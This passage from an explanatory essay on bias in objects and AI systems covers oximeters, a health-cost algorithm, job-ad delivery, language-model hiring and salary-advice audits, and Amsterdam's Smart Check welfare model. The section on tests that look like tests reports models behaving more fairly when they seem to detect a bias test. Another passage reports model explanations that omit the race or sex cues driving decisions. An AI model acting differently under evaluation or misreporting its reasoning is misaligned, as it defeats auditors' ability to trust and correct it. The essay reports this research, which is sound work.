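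For Liao and Huebner, a bias is an object's tendency to produce certain outcomes. We can find out whether a dispenser works worse for dark skin by testing it, without knowing anything about the engineers. A biased object is oppressive only if it is also in what they call "congruence" with an oppressive system, which means roughly that its bias runs in the same direction as the system's, results partly from that system and helps to maintain it. Bathroom scales that add a kilo to everybody's weight are biased, but they don't fit into any such system. The dispenser's bias does, because it is one more way people with dark skin find that the world was not designed for them.

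Liao and Huebner's main example is the Shirley card, a picture of a pale-skinned woman. Photographers calibrated colour prints from Kodak film by adjusting the printer until she looked right. As a result, darker faces often came out badly, even when the person at the printer had matched the colours carefully. Kodak later issued cards with other models, and different film for different regions. The prints improved, but some bias towards light skin remained. Liao and Huebner suspect that the developers of a single film for Asia and the Pacific paid more attention to Japan, a rich market where people tend to have lighter skin, than to Polynesia.

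Television engineers told the historian Lorna Roth that colour balance was purely a matter of physics. They were partly right. Dark skin absorbs more light, so dispensers, cameras and other devices that use light will tend to fail more often for people with dark skin, even if nobody involved has ever thought about race. This shared pattern of errors is therefore weak evidence of a social cause. But physics can't explain why companies kept selling devices with this flaw. Liao and Huebner answer that manufacturers didn't regard people with dark skin as important customers, partly because those people had less money and status.

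Garcia, who thinks racism requires a bad attitude, would object to calling a soap dispenser racist, but he could still accept this whole account of how it came to fail. The idea also extends to software, and *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things* applies it to AI systems that convey a narrow sense of what is normal without openly insulting anyone.

### The pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter provides better evidence about what physics does and doesn't explain, because an early version was designed to work on many skin tones. The device shines two kinds of light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Healthy people usually get a reading between 95% and 100%, and someone below 90% probably needs extra oxygen. Liao and Carbonell, in *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies*, credit the device with cutting anaesthesia-related deaths by 90%. But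 on average it reads too high for people with dark skin, and the error grows as their oxygen falls.

An oximeter reading that is too high can hide an emergency. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which would not usually cause alarm, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

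In the 1960s and 1970s, Hewlett-Packard sold an ear oximeter designed to be accurate on a range of skin tones. Staff could also calibrate it for each patient with a drop of blood. The device was bulky, the company left the medical business, and hospitals switched to the handier fingertip device that the Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi had invented. Laboratory studies soon showed that fingertip oximeters were less accurate on dark skin. Physics made this error likely, but engineers had already shown that they could reduce it.

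Liao and Carbonell think the bias came from inattention rather than intention. That is plausible for the first fingertip models, but less so for those sold decades later. Once the laboratory results were public, a manufacturer either missed them or knew about them and judged the error tolerable. On Garcia's view, knowingly tolerating the error would be racial disregard if the company would have acted sooner for white patients. The published history doesn't show what particular companies knew, or why they didn't fix the problem.

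Regulators also set a low standard. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Two people are far too few to measure an error that varies from person to person. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance that raised the number to at least 150 people, with a range of skin tones. FDA guidance is not binding, and new testing advice doesn't remove the oximeters that hospitals already own. Liao and Carbonell add that the agency doesn't regulate models sold for home use the way it regulates those in clinics.

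The oximeter's designers paid too little attention to skin colour, but paying attention to race can also go wrong. *Preventing Bias in Medical Devices*, a commentary on Liao and Carbonell's article, contrasts the oximeter with the spirometer, which measures how much air a patient can breathe out. American spirometers traditionally lowered the expected result by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients, so that patients were compared with others of the same race.

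Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.1 litres, the uncorrected expected volume is 4 litres, and a doctor investigates anything below 80% of the expected volume. Without a race correction, the patient is at 77.5% and gets more tests. With a correction of 13%, the expected volume drops to 3.48 litres, so the patient is at 89% and seems healthy. Liao and Carbonell object that a lower average among Black people may reflect living and working conditions rather than innate differences. If so, the correction treats damaged lungs as normal for Black people. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same reference values for every race. Ignoring race can help with the spirometer, but it would not help with the oximeter.

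### Predicting cost instead of illness

Anyone who trains a program to make predictions has to choose its target variable. What they care about is often hard to measure, so they choose something already on file. Lin and Chen list this choice among the ways data can make medical AI biased.

The best-known example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations" (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, examined the program using records from one large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score without using race, and those in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra help.

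The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. Need is hard to measure, but an insurer has a record of every bill, so the program predicted the cost of each patient's care. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and worse treatment by them.

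Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees every specialist she needs, and her care costs $7,800. The other can't get time off work, so he misses half his appointments and his care costs $6,000. If extra help goes to patients whose care costs more than $7,000, the first gets it and the second doesn't, even though he is just as ill and already gets less care.

The program predicted costs well, as its designers had trained it to do. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so anyone who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing how ill the patients were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

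To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped the healthiest white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, not the effect of retraining the program. When the researchers trained new models on different target variables, the effect was smaller. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

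Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the two teams tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Even a health-based target relies on past treatment, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Those who have had little care may therefore look healthier than they are. The resulting gap is systemic discrimination in the economists' sense if earlier discrimination by doctors kept patients away, but it may not be if the cause was distance or a lack of money.

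Nothing in the study suggests that the designers wanted to keep Black patients out, and the manufacturer's cooperation is evidence against it. But the designers deliberately chose to predict cost. Their customers, the health systems, run these care programmes partly to save money, so cost was one of the things they wanted to predict. The study doesn't report whether anyone at the company had compared patients' health by race before the researchers made contact, or had noticed the gap and done nothing about it.

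The case has since changed what developers and hospitals are expected to check. In the 2021 *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and others advise organisations to compare what a program predicts with what they want to know. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use on patients.

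### Job adverts that reach different people

Online advertising can also produce a disparity that no advertiser asked for. An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see a job advert and how much to spend. Facebook's owner, Meta, decides which of those people see it by running an automatic auction whenever there is space for an advert. In simplified form, the winner is the advert with the highest score, which is the advertiser's bid for a click multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will click.

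Suppose an employer bids $1 a click for everybody, and men and women each have a 2% chance of clicking. The advert then scores 2 cents for every user. If the best rival score for a man is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 cents, the advert wins half of the auctions for men. Shops may compete harder for women's attention, so suppose the best rival score for a woman is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 cents. The advert then wins 40% of the auctions for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, the audience is 56% male.

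Now suppose the platform predicts that men have a 2.4% chance of clicking and women have a 1.6% chance. The advert wins 60% of the auctions for men and 32% of those for women, so the audience is 65% male even though the employer has treated everyone alike.

For "Algorithmic Bias?" (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a gender-neutral advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. It reached over 20% more men than women, and this was not because women ignored it. They concluded that young women cost more to reach because other advertisers valued them highly.

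In "Discrimination Through Optimization", Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether an advert's content affected who saw it. They gave different job adverts the same targeting on Facebook. In the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers also made some pictures almost transparent, so that a computer could read them but people couldn't see them. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's software must have been predicting users' interest from the image rather than responding to their reactions to it.

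Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications explain why platforms show some job adverts to more men than women. They compared adverts for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications, such as driving for Domino's, a pizza chain whose delivery drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, a grocery delivery service whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a more male audience than the Instacart one. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without this skew.

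The same three researchers reported in 2024 that Meta showed for-profit colleges' adverts to a larger share of Black users than comparable adverts for public colleges. By then Meta had begun adjusting the delivery of housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. In 2025 Imana and colleagues found that the adjustment reduced the skew but made each person more expensive to reach.

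The employers in these cases may have no idea that their adverts reach mostly one sex. Meta's engineers set out to predict clicks and sell advertising space, and none of the audits found evidence that they wanted to keep women out of the lumber industry. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what the company did after 2019, because researchers had published evidence of the pattern by then.

Outside auditors can see who receives an advert but not the predictions behind each auction, so they can't say exactly how much of the skew comes from prices, users' past clicks or stereotypes the software has learned from images. They also usually can't follow users afterwards, so it isn't clear how many people miss out on a job because they never saw the advert.

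## Can a language model that rejects prejudice still treat groups unequally?

Companies train their language models to reject prejudice, so a single model can express good intentions and still produce unequal outcomes. A model may disagree that women are bad managers and then suggest a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same career.

### How developers train models to reject prejudice

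A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and picks up stereotypes from it. Developers then adjust the model, usually with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that reject prejudice, the language model becomes more likely to produce them.

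People who compare answers can easily spot an insult, but a model's tendency to suggest management jobs to men more often than to women only shows up over many answers. Reward models can also be biased. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports social biases in them that prompts could not reliably remove, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American Language.

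### Passing one test and failing another

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with tests that OpenAI's GPT-4 passes easily. In one, GPT-4 answered questions about people without being given enough information, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair social groups with good and bad words. They gave eight models lists of words and had them write one of two names or group labels beside each word.

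*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), calculates the score by adding the share of each group's words that fit its stereotype and subtracting 1. A score of 0 means no lean, and 1 means a complete stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, engineering or maths, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When GPT-4 divided 16 pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant word to "black", for a score of 1.

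On average, the models showed biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The perfect score for "black" and "white" probably overstates the model's racial bias, since both words are also colours and English has long used "black" for gloom and wickedness. The bias was smaller when the researchers used African names instead.

Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, such as Julia and Ben, then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. No single assignment is unfair, because somebody has to lead each workshop, so the evidence comes from the average over many couples. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, and some leaned the other way, for example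 by favouring gay candidates.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap in how models judge dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* tested 12 models, the most advanced being GPT-4, on texts in African American English and standard American English, using prompts that asked about the writer without mentioning race. The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. When prompts named African Americans openly, the associations were much more positive. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training with human feedback widened the gap, because it improved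 the models' responses when African Americans were named but not their judgments of the dialect.

Newer models show the same pattern. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They took 260 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English equivalent, and added versions in two Nigerian varieties. They measured how strongly each model linked the speaker to adjectives that matter in housing, such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than they did standard American English.

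Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse when the relationship was closer. Since Pidgin speakers are Nigerian too, nationality and race can't fully explain the results, and a dialect's prestige also seems to matter. A language model produced the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. The experiment measured adjectives rather than housing decisions.

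### Hiring audits that favour Black and female candidates

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements. The résumés in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs.

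Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues think changes in training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't show that models of that period generally favoured white candidates.

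A language model that shows almost no bias with a simple prompt can still treat groups unequally when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found almost no bias when the prompt contained little beyond a résumé. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings against discrimination, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The description of one company, Meta, praises diversity, but removing that language made little difference.

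The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex. An auditor who read only the explanations would miss the bias, like the one who searched the referral firm's messages for hostility.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) explicitly told eighteen models each applicant's race and sex and had them rate the applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a final job interview and a flat. White men without degrees got the lowest average ratings in all three settings, and Black women with degrees got the highest.

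| Average difference in rating | Loan | Interview | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman compared with man | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black compared with white | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree compared with no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Black women with degrees compared with white men without | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The degree accounts for more than half of the total gap for loans and interviews. A bank or an employer might have a reason to consider an applicant's degree, although the applicants were otherwise equally qualified. The rest of the gap comes from race and sex, which is direct discrimination. Results also varied around these averages. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower than white ones for loans.

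Some recent hiring audits find an advantage for women and minorities, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement can lower their scores. In tests of six open-weight models, assertive language lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that subtly signals who belongs lowered those of non-white candidates. An audit that uses one neutral advertisement would not detect either effect.

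### Advice can differ when hiring decisions don't

GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women alike when it acted as a recruiter, but not when it acted as an adviser. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked it and three other models for help negotiating a job offer. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only their names and pronouns indicated their sex. Across 80,000 requests, all four models suggested higher salaries to men than to women. The gap averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

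The models also ranked 25 other things a candidate might ask for. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher priority for men. In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions, 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support went to women. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver, and the models' priorities followed those ratings closely.

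The prompts did not mention children or what the candidate wanted, though a mother might welcome advice about parental leave, and nothing in it sounds hostile. A woman who sees only her own conversation can't know that a man would have been told to ask for more. The study did not follow real negotiations, so it can't show how much pay women lose. If a woman accepts less because of this advice, and her next employer bases its offer on her current pay, the gap will carry over even if that employer ignores sex.

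The same version of GPT-5.4-mini can pass a hiring audit and fail an advice audit, so the mixed results aren't simply due to older models being worse than newer ones. A salary figure can also show differences that a yes-or-no decision doesn't. If a model would advance both candidates anyway, rating one slightly higher doesn't affect that decision, but it can still affect the salary the model suggests.

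### When a test looks like a test

The format of the question can also affect how a model treats groups. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models assess appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came slightly behind white claimants, by 0.067 of a place, and Black claimants had no clear advantage or disadvantage.

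Models also divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model always gave equal shares. When the claimants' stories also differed, which made the purpose of the test less obvious, almost no splits were equal. The average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be chance, because the measure ignores which group received more and so tends to grow whenever the amounts vary more.

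Lukk suggests that the models may detect a bias test and respond in a socially approved way, or may have learned from similar tests in their training data. Equal shares may also be the right answer when people have identical needs. Lukk found that the models rarely gave equal shares when appeals differed in the cause of someone's hardship, which supports the idea that they respond specially to race and sex. But the cause of hardship may be relevant to who should get help, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

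A test of whether models are especially careful about race should also vary another detail that shouldn't matter, such as a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models always ranked otherwise identical candidates as ties, whether the candidates differed in apparent race or in a hobby, so ties don't show that a model is being especially careful about race. When the researchers asked the models what these comparisons were for, 89% of the answers called them fairness or bias tests, even when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood.

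Across 40,726 requests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any difference they found between groups. They did not find the switch from an advantage in ratings to a penalty in rankings that Lukk had reported.

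These results are closer to Chupilkin's than they look. In hiring, Black names still got ratings 0.047 points higher on the 1-to-5 scale, or about 1.2% of the range. Chupilkin found differences between Black and white applicants of 0.9% to 1.6% of the range. Whether an audit reports a small bias or none can therefore depend on its statistical threshold. The null result rules out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported for hiring, but not for lending or triage. The test also signalled race only through names, so it didn't measure whether the same models judge people by dialect.

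Other studies also suggest that models respond differently to prompts that look like tests. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that six open-weight models were more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he" when prompts resembled a gender-bias test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini produced far fewer stereotypes on tasks that looked like bias tests than on other tasks, while xAI's Grok-4.1 produced many on both. Employers who want to know how a model will treat applicants should therefore test it on the type of decision it will make, using their real prompts and advertisements.

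### Can a model have intentions?

It's unclear whether a language model can have the ill will or disregard that Garcia thinks racism requires. Hofmann and colleagues write that language models "embody covert racism", and some people could accept this as literally true. If an attitude is just a lasting tendency to respond to people in certain ways, a model that praises African Americans when the group is named but judges their dialect negatively has much the same attitude as a person who does so.

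Others think that only a mind that could have cared is capable of disregard, and that patterns in a model's output don't show that it has one. Researchers can study the patterns without taking a side. Bai and colleagues borrow tests from psychology but say they do not mean to anthropomorphise models, and Gao and Kreiss define "testing mode" as a change in behaviour, not as a distinct state inside the model. Comparing models with people doesn't settle the matter either, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view on which even human implicit bias comes from regularities in people's surroundings instead of deep personal prejudice.

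Researchers can measure the values a language model states, how it represents groups internally, and how it treats them. Good results on one of these don't guarantee good results on another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open-weight models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models approved Black and white applicants at similar rates. However, the difference between their internal representations of the two groups grew as they processed the applications, and the researchers could reverse many decisions by artificially strengthening that difference. Someone could therefore make the models treat applicants unequally, for example by retraining them slightly, though the results don't show that the models do so in normal use.

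Changing how a model represents race and gender internally can also make it fairer. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from white candidates and men from women, and fixed both at a neutral midpoint. This cut the hiring gaps to below 2.5 percentage points. But *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which tested systems that recommend products or content, reports that making a model less sensitive to gender internally did not reduce the differences in its recommendations by a similar amount.

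A model that advances one of two otherwise identical candidates because of their name discriminates directly, whether or not it has a mind. Garcia would need to know more before calling that racist. If models can't have attitudes, he would have to look for ill will or disregard among the people who built the model or chose to use it.

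## Does trying harder to be fair make AI systems fairer?

If bias in AI systems came mainly from the attitudes of the people behind them, people who cared more about fairness, or worked harder at it, should build fairer systems. Researchers tested this on engineers, and Amsterdam spent years trying to make a welfare system fair.

### Better data or better reminders

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict how well people do at maths from facts in a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. The engineers trained their programs on an international survey of adult skills, then predicted scores for 20,000 other people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also checked whether changing only the sex in a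 person's data changed the prediction.

They randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- a skewed sample that under-represented women who are good at maths
- a representative sample
- the skewed sample with a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the skewed sample with the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples

They also varied the rewards. Students faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit, according to the trial's registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019).

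The data made the most difference. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased predictions. A third of that benefit came from greater effort, because these engineers worked longer and responded more to the rewards.

Trying harder to be fair helps less when the data is bad. Suppose half of all women would score 270 on the test and half would score 230, so women average 250. If a skewed sample has three low scorers for every high scorer, the women in it average 240. An engineer who fits her program closely to this sample will underestimate women's average score by about 10 points, and a closer fit won't help. She could correct the error by counting each high-scoring woman three times, but only if she can work out how the sample differs from the population.

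The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, minorities or low scorers on an implicit bias test wrote less biased code. But male engineers tended to make the same errors as each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. A mixed team can therefore help even if none of its members is less prejudiced than other engineers.

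This experiment is good evidence about data but weaker evidence about motives. An implicit bias test measures quick associations, not how much someone wants to be fair, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The researchers also graded every program on a representative group, so the goals of accuracy and fairness aligned. In a company that grades programs against its own skewed records, extra effort could go into copying the skew. The four-page summary of the results gives few effect sizes beyond the one-third share, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment directly.

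### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful with algorithms. The national government had used one to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later reconstructed what happened. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main article.

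When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted an AI system, Smart Check, to take over this first screening so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

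The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved the project.

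In March 2022 the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates that advised Amsterdam, said the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that the city hosts, the council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of birth year as a risk factor. The designers removed age and some other variables but continued with the model.

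### The bias that came back reversed

The designers had trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two problems with these records. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The labels also depended on staff judgement, so the model could learn their mistakes.

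In a first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no data on nationality or sex, so other data must have served as proxies for them.

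The city also did something unusual and tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that didn't, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and suspicion, and the nationality gap almost disappeared. The designers did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that this would be hard to detect.

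The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that these were barely more likely to uncover a problem than the caseworkers' had been.

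Problem cases were so common in the training data that the model's threshold for flagging someone was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance conflicts with the reporters' findings, which are easier to check because Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals it received from the city.

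The evidence on bias may really have been inconclusive, at least for sex. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women were wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

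Stopping the project didn't make the process fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its biases. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those human biases.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. Even a perfectly fair Smart Check would not have addressed the first two problems.

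### Why one model can be both fair and unfair

Amsterdam's officials also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much this choice matters.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
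| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

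Better engineering can't always satisfy every measure at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017), using this relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flags anyway.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group whose applications really do need investigating.
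- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of problem applications that the model catches.

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people with nothing wrong gives the false-positive rate.

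Suppose a model screens applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 80% of the applications it flags need investigating (PPV), and it flags 80% of those that need investigating (TPR). In the first group, 500 applications need investigating. The model catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500, or 20%. In the second group, 200 applications need investigating. The model catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, or 5%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to face an investigation.

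The city could cut the first group's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping its flags equally reliable, but the model would then catch only 20% of that group's problem cases instead of 80%. It could instead set the false-positive rate at 10% and the true-positive rate at 80% for both groups, but then 89% of flags would be correct in the first group and 67% in the second.

When base rates differ between groups, officials using an imperfect model have to choose which gaps to accept. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias in this situation always makes another worse, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together and a perfect one would close them all. Amsterdam's correction narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. It also made things worse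 for full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

The base rates can also be wrong. If investigators used to record harmless mistakes as serious ones more often for migrants than for others, the migrants' base rate would look higher than it was. Part of the apparent conflict between fairness measures would then come from the records rather than from differences in behaviour.

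### When a fairness rule harms the group it is meant to help

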